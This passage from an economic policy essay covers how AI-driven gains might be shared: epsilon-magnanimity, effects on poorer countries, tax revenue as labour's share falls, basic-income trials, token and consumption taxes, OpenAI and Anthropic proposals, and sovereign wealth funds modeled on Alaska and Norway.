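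Philosophers also disagree about whether such principles apply across borders. Rawls limited the difference principle to a single society and thought that rich countries owed poor ones only enough help to establish decent institutions. Charles Beitz, Simon Caney and others would apply similar principles to the whole world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh side with them because trade rules and sanctions bind people everywhere, and few can opt out. They add that we can criticise the present economy without settling the matter, because an economy in which poor nutrition has stunted 150 million children fails even Frankfurt's test.

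### A small share of a vast economy

Bostrom and colleagues think much of this dispute would matter less in an extremely rich world. This is the idea behind epsilon-magnanimity, named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Under it, a tiny share of all resources would go to aims that a limited amount of money can satisfy and that hardly anyone opposes except on grounds of cost.

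Their main example is an income of $40,000 a year for everyone, plus excellent health care and other services, at a cost of 5% of world output. The income alone would cost $304 trillion a year for 7.6 billion people, so world output would have to be $6,080 trillion. That is 75 times world output in 2017 at market exchange rates, or about 50 times at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The table repeats the calculation with approximate figures for 2025.

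| | Original | 2025, same income | 2025, income adjusted for US inflation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Population | 7.6 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Income per person | $40,000 | $40,000 | $52,500 |
| World output needed | $6,080 trillion | $6,560 trillion | $8,610 trillion |
| Multiple of output at market exchange rates | 75 | 56 | 74 |
| Multiple of output at purchasing power parity | 48 | 32 | 42 |

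Inflation accounts for most of the reason the goal looks much closer than it did in 2017. The world still needs five or six doublings of output to reach it. Six doublings would take about 210 years at the past century's rate of growth per person, or six years if output doubled every year, as in Hanson's scenario.

Today, 5% of world output would give each person about $710 a year. Bostrom and colleagues think the case for a guaranteed income would be much stronger after the transition, because the same percentage would buy far more and nobody would worry about people giving up work that machines could do.

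They apply the same reasoning to foreign aid. If a country were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving 10% would be hardly better than giving 0.1%, but giving nothing would be much worse. The priority would then be to ensure that those in control care at least slightly about other people. This is a reason to spread power widely. If a single ruler has a 30% chance of being slightly generous, there is a 70% chance that nobody gets anything. With ten independent rulers, each controlling enough to pay for everyone, that chance falls below 3%.

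Foreign aid gives this idea some support. Rich donor countries gave about $212 billion in 2024, or a third of 1% of their national income. If their economies grew fiftyfold and they gave the same percentage, aid would come to nearly $13,000 a year for each person in the poorest tenth of humanity.

But donors have not become more generous as they have grown richer. They gave about half of 1% of national income in the early 1960s, and several have made large cuts since 2024. Giving $3 a day to each of the poorest 820 million people, even if they had no other income, would take less than half of 1% of world output at purchasing power parity. The world could afford this now but has not done it, partly because of wars and corrupt governments and partly because voters prefer to spend the money at home. Growth would make this aid easier to afford, but it would not remove any of these obstacles.

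### What a generous minimum cannot buy

An income of $40,000 for everyone would end poverty as we know it, but other people would control the remaining 95% of output. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those people could do with it.

Land is less of a problem than one might expect, at least for housing. The Earth has about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If everyone spent the same fraction of their income on land, people living on the minimum would together get 5% of it, or about 610 square metres each, which is enough for a house and a garden. But richer people would still outbid them for the most desirable places, like the lakeside land mentioned earlier. Rents might also rise faster than other prices, so a minimum fixed as a percentage of output would protect people better than one fixed in dollars.

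Status is more difficult, because nobody can rank higher unless someone else ranks lower. Adam Smith observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear in public without shame. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think access to technology now plays a similar role. If rich parents could buy their children much longer lives or better memories, a child without these advantages might be healthy and well fed but still unable to compete for any position that mattered. What counts as enough therefore rises as other people get richer, which makes Frankfurt's standard harder to separate from equality.

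Power is the strongest reason to doubt that a minimum is enough. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls a right non-fungible if no quantity of goods would leave a person exactly as well off after a change to that right. If you would not give up your vote or control over your medical treatment for any sum, governments could not make up for the loss with transfers and would have to protect the right directly. Perrier works out what follows if such rights exist, but the mathematics cannot show that they do. Some people would probably sell their vote for $40,000 a year. But they would regret it if the buyers later stopped paying, because without a vote they would have no way to get the payments restored.

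Rawls put equal political liberty ahead of the difference principle, so higher incomes could not justify letting a few owners control elections. Frankfurt accepted that economic inequality can be bad when it leads to unequal influence. On either view, a generous minimum would be enough only if people also kept political power that the owners of AI could not buy.

### Countries without leading AI companies

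A person's claim to the gains is worth little unless a government can collect the money. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so most governments would have to get their citizens' share from companies they neither own nor regulate.

Poorer countries could first lose income from exports. Many have developed by selling cheap labour, through clothing factories or call centres. Ruan cites a warning by Korinek and Stiglitz that AI may reverse this progress. Suppose American companies pay a Philippine call centre $10 an hour for each of 100,000 workers, and AI can do the same work for $4. At 2,000 hours a year, the Philippines loses $2 billion of exports. The American clients save $1.2 billion, and the AI company receives the other $800 million. The world as a whole may be better off, since the workers could do something else, but none of the gain goes to the Philippines.

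The tax base moves too. The Philippine government used to tax the workers' wages and spending. Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. The Philippines can charge sales tax when its residents buy AI services, but not when an American bank uses AI to answer American customers.

Governments have tried to change these rules. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan to let the countries where customers live tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals. It would have applied to a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. If an AI company had $200 billion in revenue and $80 billion in profit, those countries could have taxed $15 billion of the profit between them. A country with 1% of the company's sales could have taxed $150 million, raising about $38 million at a 25% rate. Even this modest plan never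 took effect, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States.

Citizens of these countries would also miss out on dividends from national funds. If an American fund paid out $1 trillion a year, each American would receive about $2,900. The same sum divided among everyone in the world would come to about $120 each. That is a small amount to most Americans, but it would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by at least a tenth.

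### What UNDP and the IMF have found

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse roughly half a century in which many poorer countries gradually caught up with richer ones. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* compares this danger with the nineteenth century. Incomes in different regions were almost equal in 1800, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. According to UNDP, two in three people in some rich countries already use AI, compared with close to 5% in many of the poorest.

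*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of AI on growth using the International Monetary Fund's model of the world economy. It assumes that each country's productivity gain depends on how many of its jobs AI could affect, how ready the country is to adopt AI, and whether it can get the necessary chips and data. AI could substantially affect up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Poorer countries are therefore less exposed to job losses but also have less to gain.

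In the more optimistic case modeled by Cerutti and colleagues, AI raised world output by nearly 4% over ten years and American output by 5.6%. Gains in advanced economies could be more than double those in low-income countries. When the model restricted poorer countries' access to AI, AI's effect on American growth was more than three times its effect on growth in low-income countries. Better preparation closed only part of the gap.

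These differences would widen the income gap between rich and poor countries only slightly. If an average American is 50 times as rich as someone in a poor country, and their incomes rise by 5.6% and 2.7%, the ratio rises to about 51. The model leaves out unemployment and inequality within countries, and it does not assume anything like superintelligence. It is useful evidence about which countries will gain first from today's AI, but not about how far apart they would end up if machines did nearly all the work.

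In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues studied 16 industries in 56 economies, and they also expect generative AI to widen income gaps between countries in the near term. UNDP is more hopeful about Asia and the Pacific. It thinks AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth there, four times the boost to world growth that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, considers possible over the next decade.

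Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, sees no apparent effect on employment so far. But IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI. She also reports that advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries. In Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026), she says that countries in the AI supply chain are the first to benefit from the investment boom. A country that makes chips or servers can therefore gain without having a leading AI company, but few of the poorest countries make either.

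### Sharing the gains across borders

Most international proposals aim to help poorer countries use AI rather than give them a share of the profits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, along with transfers of technology and computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global AI fund with a target of $3 billion. That is less than 50 cents per person in the developing world, so it could pay for training and some shared computers but not replace lost wages.

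Such help makes sense while people still work, because it lets them produce more. It would do much less if machines replaced them, since a country full of skilled AI users would have little to sell. People would then need a share of the income itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention one proposal, a Windfall Trust that would belong to everyone alive and receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI. Like the windfall clause, it would depend on companies agreeing to pay.

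States have been more willing to endorse sharing in principle than to commit money to it. More than 170 have ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress but does not specify how much one country owes another. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most have never done so. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to help developing countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure, but the funding is voluntary.

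The closest precedent for paying the world for shared knowledge comes from biology. Companies use public databases of genetic sequences, many of them from plants and microbes in poorer countries, to develop drugs and seeds. In 2025 the members of the UN biodiversity convention launched the Cali Fund, which asks large companies that profit from this data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. At 1% of profits, an AI company with $80 billion in annual profit would pay $800 million a year. But contributions to the fund are voluntary, and the first ones were tiny.

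## Safety nets when wages shrink as a source of income and tax

Contributions to international funds are mostly voluntary, but a government can compel its own residents and companies to pay. Rich countries already spend about a fifth of national output on pensions, health care and other social programs. They raise much of this money from wages, and they design many of their benefits for people who lose a job but will soon find another. If machines replaced most workers, this revenue would fall, and the benefit rules would no longer suit the many people who could not find new work.

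### Insurance, poverty relief and spending in a slump

Safety nets insure people against losing a job, keep them out of poverty, and sustain spending when the economy shrinks. One payment can do all three. A welder who earned $1,000 a week and now gets $500 in unemployment benefit recovers part of her wage, can still feed her children, and keeps spending in local shops. But the best kind of payment differs for each aim. Insurance pays more to people who earned more, poverty relief gives more to people who have less, and support for spending works best if it arrives quickly and ends when business recovers.

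Unemployment insurance is cheap because few people claim it at once. If everyone earned the same, and a tax on the remaining wages replaced half of each lost wage, the tax rate would be 2.6% with 5% of workers unemployed, 5.6% with 10% unemployed, and 50% with half unemployed.

The rules of unemployment insurance would also stop making sense. Most American states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks and require claimants to look for work, but requiring people to search does not create jobs. Linking benefits to past wages would be harder to defend. Ten years after machines replaced them both, a former lawyer would still receive more than a former cleaner, even though neither could earn anything. A young person who had never found a job would have no past wage on which to base a benefit.

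Governments usually borrow to support spending in a slump because they expect revenue to recover. An automated economy might need no such stimulus, with record output and plenty of investment, but people without wages would still need money. Borrowing would be a poor way to support them, since their need would not go away.

### Halving the labour share in the US budget

According to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue. The government collected about $4.9 trillion in 2024, so taxes on labour raised roughly $3.3 trillion. Taxes on companies and on individuals' investment income raised about $1.4 trillion.

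Suppose labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 30%, capital's share rises from 40% to 70%, and total income stays the same. If the average tax rate on each kind of income also stays the same, tax revenue from labour halves and tax revenue from capital rises by three-quarters.

| Federal revenue, trillions of dollars | 2024 | Labour share halved | Capital taxed 25% more heavily | Economy 14% larger instead |
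|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labour | 3.28 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.87 |
| Capital | 1.39 | 2.43 | 3.03 | 2.77 |
| Other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Total | 4.92 | 4.32 | 4.92 | 4.92 |

The gap is $0.6 trillion, or 12% of revenue. Either growth or a moderate increase in capital taxes could close it. But if the new capital income went untaxed, for example because owners never sold their shares, the gap would be $1.64 trillion and the economy would have to grow by half to close it.

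Supporting people would cost the government much more than the lost tax revenue. American employers spend about $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits. If half of that disappeared, replacing half of what workers had lost would cost about $3.7 trillion a year, six times the revenue gap in the table. If output doubled while labour's share halved, total pay would still be about $15 trillion and federal revenue would be about $8.6 trillion. The budget is therefore most at risk if workers lose their incomes well before output grows, or if the government cannot tax the growth.

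The assumption that average tax rates will stay the same is somewhat optimistic, because the best-paid workers pay the highest rates. RAND reports that the top tenth of earners contribute about a third of all federal revenue through income tax, and that AI may displace lawyers, analysts and programmers first.

Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner reach a more hopeful result by including growth. Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that AI reduces projected federal debt in all of the economists' scenarios, by 39 to 49 percentage points of annual output over 30 years. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to those at the top. Even so, debt rises from 101% of output today to at least 126% in 2056, because the government taxes capital income lightly. If it taxed that income at ordinary rates, debt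 would fall below today's level.

Higher taxes on the remaining wages would not work for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise. As a share of output it is

*s* ÷ (1 + *e* × *s*),

where *s* is labour's share of income and *e* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and 9.5% when it is 10%. American taxes at all levels of government now come to about 25% of output. With a labour share of 30%, a tax on labour could barely match that, and only at a rate of 87%.

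### Four kinds of income support

Governments could replace lost wages in several ways. The table uses American figures, with a basic income of $1,000 a month for illustration.

| | Who gets it | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | People who recently lost a job that qualifies | Under $50 billion in a normal year, over $500 billion in 2020 | Weeks, but sometimes months when claims surge |
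| Wage insurance | People who take a worse-paid job | Low while few people qualify | Only after they find the new job |
| Negative income tax | People with low incomes | Rises as earnings fall | Slow if it relies on annual tax returns |
| Universal basic income | Every adult | About $3.2 trillion a year before taxes recover any of it | Fast, if the government has everyone's bank details |

Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one, so it doesn't help people who can't find a job. If a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000, a scheme that covers half the loss gives her $10,000 a year for a limited time. According to Anthropic's economic policy framework (June 2026), American evidence suggests that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

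A negative income tax pays people with low earnings, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and has $17,000 in total. A basic income of $12,000 combined with a 50% tax on those earnings leaves them with the same amount. The main difference is that a basic income pays everyone first and recovers money from richer people later.

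The difference in cost also shrinks as jobs disappear. Suppose 90 of 100 adults earn $60,000 and ten earn nothing. The negative income tax costs $120,000 and the basic income costs $1.2 million before taxes. If 90 earn nothing instead, the negative income tax costs $1.08 million, almost as much as the basic income. There is then little reason to check everyone's earnings just to avoid paying the ten who still have jobs.

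### What cash trials have found

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped start and fund, ran the largest American trial of a guaranteed income. Between 2020 and 2023, it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A randomly chosen comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household income averaged about $30,000 a year, so the $1,000 payments equaled about 40 percent of that income.

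Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients of the payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent about $310 a month more, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport, and gave more to friends and relatives. They did not find better jobs, and early reductions in stress faded after the first year.

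The random assignment makes this good evidence that a modest payment reduces work slightly. But in a German trial published in 2025, 122 people who received €1,200 a month for three years worked about as many hours as the comparison group. They saved roughly a third of the money. The German sample was much smaller and included only people who lived alone.

In a trial in Kenya, a charity gave money to whole villages, so the trial could also detect effects on local businesses. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who expected payments for 12 years did not work less overall, though some left wage labour to run small businesses. Because the charity supplied the money, the trial did not include the taxes that a national program would need.

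These trials provide little evidence about full automation. Recipients lived in economies where employers still wanted workers, and most kept earning wages on top of the payments. They also knew the payments would end, which gave them a reason to stay employable. In Texas and Illinois, there were too few recipients to affect rents or wages. Landlords might raise rents if everyone received the money. And if nobody had wages, $1,000 a month would be most people's whole income.

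The trials were also designed to test whether payments lead people to work fewer hours. That matters today because somebody else must do the work or it won't get done, but it would matter much less if machines could do the work more cheaply. People would then need to know whether the payments would continue for decades after they had lost the power to strike, and no three-year trial can test that.

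### Taxes on consumption, capital, robots and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should change what they tax as machines replace workers. They propose relying mainly on consumption taxes while people still consume most of what the economy produces. If AI systems later kept most of the output for their own purposes, governments would tax those systems' capital directly.

| Tax | What it falls on | What it distorts | When they would use it |
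|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Whatever people buy | Encourages evasion and untaxed work at home | Main tax as wages shrink |
| Token or robot-service tax on consumers | AI output and services that people buy for themselves | Shifts spending to untaxed services | Alongside a consumption tax |
| Compute or robot tax | Hardware that produces other things | Discourages investment | Mainly once AI absorbs most output |
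| Tax on ordinary capital returns | Interest and normal profits | Discourages saving | Supporting role at first, main tax later |
| Tax on rents | Land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits | Nothing, if officials identify the rent correctly | Throughout |

They prefer consumption taxes because of how other taxes affect saving. Suppose an investment returns 10% a year and the government takes 40% of each year's return. Someone who spends the money after one year can buy about 4% less than she could without the tax. If she waits 30 years, she can buy 67% less, because the lost returns would have compounded. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction whether she spends the money now or later.

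Raising all current American revenue this way would require a tax of about 37.5% on top of prices. Poor people spend most of what they have, so a consumption tax alone takes a large share of it. Equal payments to everyone can more than offset this. Suppose the tax is 50% and everyone receives $15,000. A person with no other income can buy $10,000 of goods and pays $5,000 in tax. Someone who buys $1 million of goods pays $500,000 in tax and receives the same $15,000.

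This approach has two problems for continuity. A sudden switch to consumption taxes would reduce what existing savings can buy. If prices rose by 37.5%, a retiree with $300,000 would lose about $82,000 of purchasing power, even though she had already paid income tax on much of that money. Consumption taxes also leave ownership concentrated. A founder with $1 trillion who bought $10 million of goods a year would pay $3.75 million in tax and keep control of the companies. Korinek and Lockwood judge policies mainly by how much people can consume, but clause (ii) of continuity also covers wealth and power. That favours using some capital taxes earlier than they recommend, even if that slows growth.

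Taxing rents avoids much of this trade-off. A rent is a return above the level needed to persuade someone to invest, so taxing it doesn't discourage investment. But rents are hard to recognise. Suppose ten start-ups each cost $1 billion, nine fail and the tenth is worth $12 billion. The winner's $11 billion gain looks like a rent, but investors across all ten earned only 20% in total. A tax that took most of the winner's gain would make the whole group unprofitable.

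A token tax charges for each unit of text a model processes or produces. *Token Taxes*, a paper hosted by the Oxford Martin School, recommends collecting the tax at the point of sale, which would let a country tax AI services its residents buy from abroad. Auditors would first verify token counts from outside the model and could later inspect the system itself. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, much as value-added taxes refund the tax firms pay on their inputs. Otherwise a bakery might stop using AI to plan its deliveries and go back to a method that wastes fuel.

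Gordon and Patel object that a tax cannot both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, since people who use less AI also pay less tax. Even if use did not fall, the tax base would be small. If companies sold $200 billion of tokens a year, a 10% tax would raise $20 billion, about 3% of the $0.6 trillion gap calculated above. Exempting businesses would reduce the revenue further.

Taxing robots or computing power early can still make sense if the aim is to influence which machines companies build. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such a tax can encourage technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. This reason no longer applies once labour has lost most of its value.

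Korinek and Lockwood imagine an economy dominated by an AI that owns all the capital, reinvests most of its output and buys nothing that people sell. The government decides each year how much to take for people and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual rate to take equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. It can be about 11% if people are less willing to accept low consumption now for more later.

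Suppose the AI starts with 100 units and has 120 after a year of growth. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2 to grow. An 11% tax gives them 13.2 at first, but after about 14 years the 4% tax gives them more each year. In this model, a government can still collect tax from an AI that owns everything, which is doubtful for the reasons discussed earlier.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

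The two companies' proposals overlap a good deal. In a policy paper released in April 2026, OpenAI called for higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and possibly on "automated labor". According to CFO Dive, these taxes are meant to protect programs such as Social Security and Medicaid from a shrinking tax base. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* lists other ideas, including tax incentives for companies that keep and train workers, more jobs in care work, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. Cutting the week from 40 hours raises the cost of each hour by 25%, so workers would have to produce 25% more per hour to offset it. OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund.

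OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also proposes benefits that workers keep when they change employers. These would help people who move between jobs, but someone no employer will hire would also need an income.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) presents initial ideas from outside economists, including token taxes, a value-added tax and a low annual tax on business wealth, and states that these are not necessarily the company's own positions. One proposal would spend about $700 million a year on workers displaced by automation, and more if displacement increased. If a million workers were displaced, $700 million would come to $700 each.

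The framework of June 2026 is more specific and matches measures to the unemployment rate:

- **About 5%:** wage insurance, training grants, and investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies.
- **About 10%:** longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used up their benefits or never found a first job, and regulation to slow displacement at every firm.
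- **Above historical peaks:** continuing income support that moves towards the same minimum for everyone, with new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use among the possible sources of money.

Anthropic admits that some early measures could do harm if jobs never returned. Tax credits for keeping workers, for example, would tie people's income more closely to employment just when a country needed to separate the two. Anthropic is also "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the most extreme case, which leaves a gap in its framework where the need would be greatest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further the same month, saying that lasting job losses might require a universal basic income paid for by AI companies or by a higher capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

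Critics doubt that OpenAI's ideas commit it to much. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* notes that the company named no tax rates and no way to collect the money. Without a rate, nobody can calculate what a tax would cost OpenAI, so the company gives up little by endorsing one. Goldman (2026) reports that some critics saw OpenAI's paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The paper presents its ideas as a starting point for discussion, and they had drawn more than 400 responses by June.

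The Tax Foundation, an American research group, opposes any special tax treatment for AI. In an essay in Fortune (2026), it argues that good taxes have low rates and broad bases whatever the technology, and that mass displacement of workers is still speculation. It also argues that earlier labour-saving inventions left the division of income between labour and capital roughly stable. This is a reasonable case against taxing businesses' use of AI now, but it does not settle what to do if production no longer requires workers.

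Any country that acts alone also risks losing investment. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes an international tax that rises with a company's profits and builds on the existing global minimum tax. It would address the shift from labour to capital and the concentration of profits, but it needs the kind of cooperation the United States refused in 2025.

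### What governments have enacted

Lawmakers have several options for taxing AI. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, describes taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate, and argues that some could make companies pay for local harms or limit their power as well as raise revenue. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax on data centres to help affected workers and communities. In August 2026, Representative Casar announced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The bill would tax AI tokens and spend the money on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

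Measures already in force are much narrower. Maryland has charged a 3% sales tax on data and information technology services since July 2025, and Chicago taxes businesses' use of cloud computing. Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners* reports that President Trump signed a law on 3 December 2026 to make data centres pay more of the cost of the electricity grid. The law protects other customers from higher bills but does not help people who lose their wages.

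The 2025 federal tax law created investment accounts for children, with a $1,000 deposit for each American born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to extend these accounts to adults. At a real return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by the time a child turns 18, so Anthropic concedes that the accounts cannot make up for job losses that happen soon.

### Support that starts automatically

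OpenAI and Anthropic both want some support to begin automatically when the labour market deteriorates. Automatic payments arrive sooner than payments that need a new law, and legislators would agree on the terms before they knew which industries or regions would need the money. A legislature could still repeal the payments, but opponents would have to win a vote to stop them instead of blocking one to start them.

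The United States has had such a program, Extended Benefits, since 1970. It lengthens unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that it often starts late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly added emergency extensions. The program is also designed for temporary rises in unemployment. One of its triggers requires a rate of at least 6.5% that is also at least 1.1 times the rate in one of the previous two years. If unemployment jumped from 5% to 12% and stayed there, a state that relied on this trigger would lose the extra benefits in the third year, because the rate would have been 12% in both previous years.

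Triggers based on sudden increases can also miss slow ones. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government send out cash when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This rule detects recessions early, but unemployment that rose steadily by 0.4 points a year would never set it off, even after rising eight points in 20 years.

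The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. Suppose a town has 160 people with jobs and eight looking for work, an unemployment rate of 4.8%. If 16 workers lose their jobs and keep looking, the rate rises to 14.3%. If 12 of those 16 stop looking, it rises to only 7.7%, below the 10% level in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic therefore recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income as well. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs, adjusted for age, would account for the people who stopped looking.

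The rule for ending support matters as much as the rule for starting it. OpenAI would end its emergency package when conditions stabilise, but conditions could stabilise with a third of adults permanently out of work. Continuing payments until employment or other income had recovered would avoid ending support while so many people still needed it.

Automatic support also needs funding. Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes putting the tax revenue in a protected fund and deciding later how to help displaced workers. A 10% tax on $200 billion of tokens a year would raise $100 billion over five years. That would cover about ten days of replacing half of lost wages if labour's share halved, based on the cost calculated earlier.

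## Public ownership: wealth funds and stakes in AI companies

A tax on AI use raises little money while AI companies' sales are small compared with what investors expect them to earn later. A government that owned shares in these companies would immediately have a claim on part of those expected earnings. It could keep the shares in a public wealth fund, whose returns would pay for services or for dividends to citizens. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI all spoke in favour of giving the public a stake in AI, though they had stakes of very different sizes in mind.

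### Owning shares and taxing profits

If a company is worth $1 trillion and makes a profit of $10 billion a year, a 21% tax on its profit raises $2.1 billion a year. A 5% stake is worth $50 billion, but it produces no cash until the company pays a dividend or the government sells. If the company's value triples because investors expect much larger profits, the stake gains $100 billion at once, while tax revenue stays at $2.1 billion until the profits arrive. If the company's value instead falls by 80%, the stake loses $40 billion.

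A profit tax already makes the state something like a part-owner of a company. At 21%, the tax collects about a fifth of the company's profits for as long as it lasts, much like a non-voting 21% stake. But it collects nothing from a company that has yet to make a profit. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to make one. This is why Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wants companies to pay in stock, which he calls "far more valuable" than profits.

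The risk to the public depends on how the government gets the shares. If it buys them, it can lose everything it paid. If companies donate them or hand them over as a tax, the government cannot end up worse off than it began. But if it has promised citizens a yearly payment and the shares lose most of their value, it must cut the payment or find the money elsewhere.

Ordinary shares also carry votes. A 5% holder rarely decides anything alone, while a holder of half the votes can block almost any decision. A government that wants the money but not control can take non-voting shares or promise to vote with the board.

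### How Alaska and Norway do it

Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the fund's principal. Legislators can spend only the investment earnings, and a 2018 law limits the yearly withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. The governor appoints the trustees of the state-owned corporation that invests the money.

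*Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), from Alaska News, a local site that drafts some stories with AI, gives figures from the fund's annual report. The fund returned 12.42% in the year to June 2026 and ended with $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each Alaskan. The $3.8 billion it sent to the state made up about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend as they choose.

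Alaskans each received a $1,000 dividend and $200 of energy relief in 2026, both set by the legislature, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026). The relief came from extra oil revenue and cost nearly $128 million, according to KYUK's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (2026). That implies about 640,000 recipients, so the dividend cost about $640 million. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that the state took $4.0 billion from the Permanent Fund's earnings for its new budget and the dividend. The dividend accounts for less than a sixth of that amount, and the rest pays for public services.

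The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but that bought more than three times as much then. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The fund is hard for politicians to empty, but Alaskans have no secure right to any particular payment from it.

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns stakes in many fields, and puts its net income from oil and gas into the fund. The finance ministry sets the investment rules with parliament's approval, and the central bank invests the money. At the end of September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.35 trillion, or $420,000 for each Norwegian.

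Norway's wealth fund invests only abroad and cannot hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company. Milliyet's *Norveç Varlık Fonu üçüncü çeyrekte zarar açıkladı* (2026) puts the fund's holdings at more than 7,100 companies in 71 countries, or about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The fund does not pay citizens directly; the money it provides goes into the national budget. Over time, the government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it estimates at 3% a year. At the fund's present value, that is about $12,600 a year for each Norwegian.

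Alaska's and Norway's funds turned income from something the state already owned or taxed into a wide range of investments. A fund made up of shares in AI companies would instead tie the public's money to one industry. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports a related objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, who points out that Alaska and Norway never had to take their resources from private owners. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim on the shares too.

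### The American proposals of 2026

OpenAI's proposal is the least definite. Its April 2026 policy paper called for a fund that would give a stake in AI-driven growth to "every citizen—including those not invested in financial markets". Sanders's summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes this as support for his own plan. The summary also says that Anthropic proposed national funds with stakes in AI, but that idea came from outside economists, and Anthropic published it without necessarily endorsing it.

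Sam Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, according to July reports described in Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). He also suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan.

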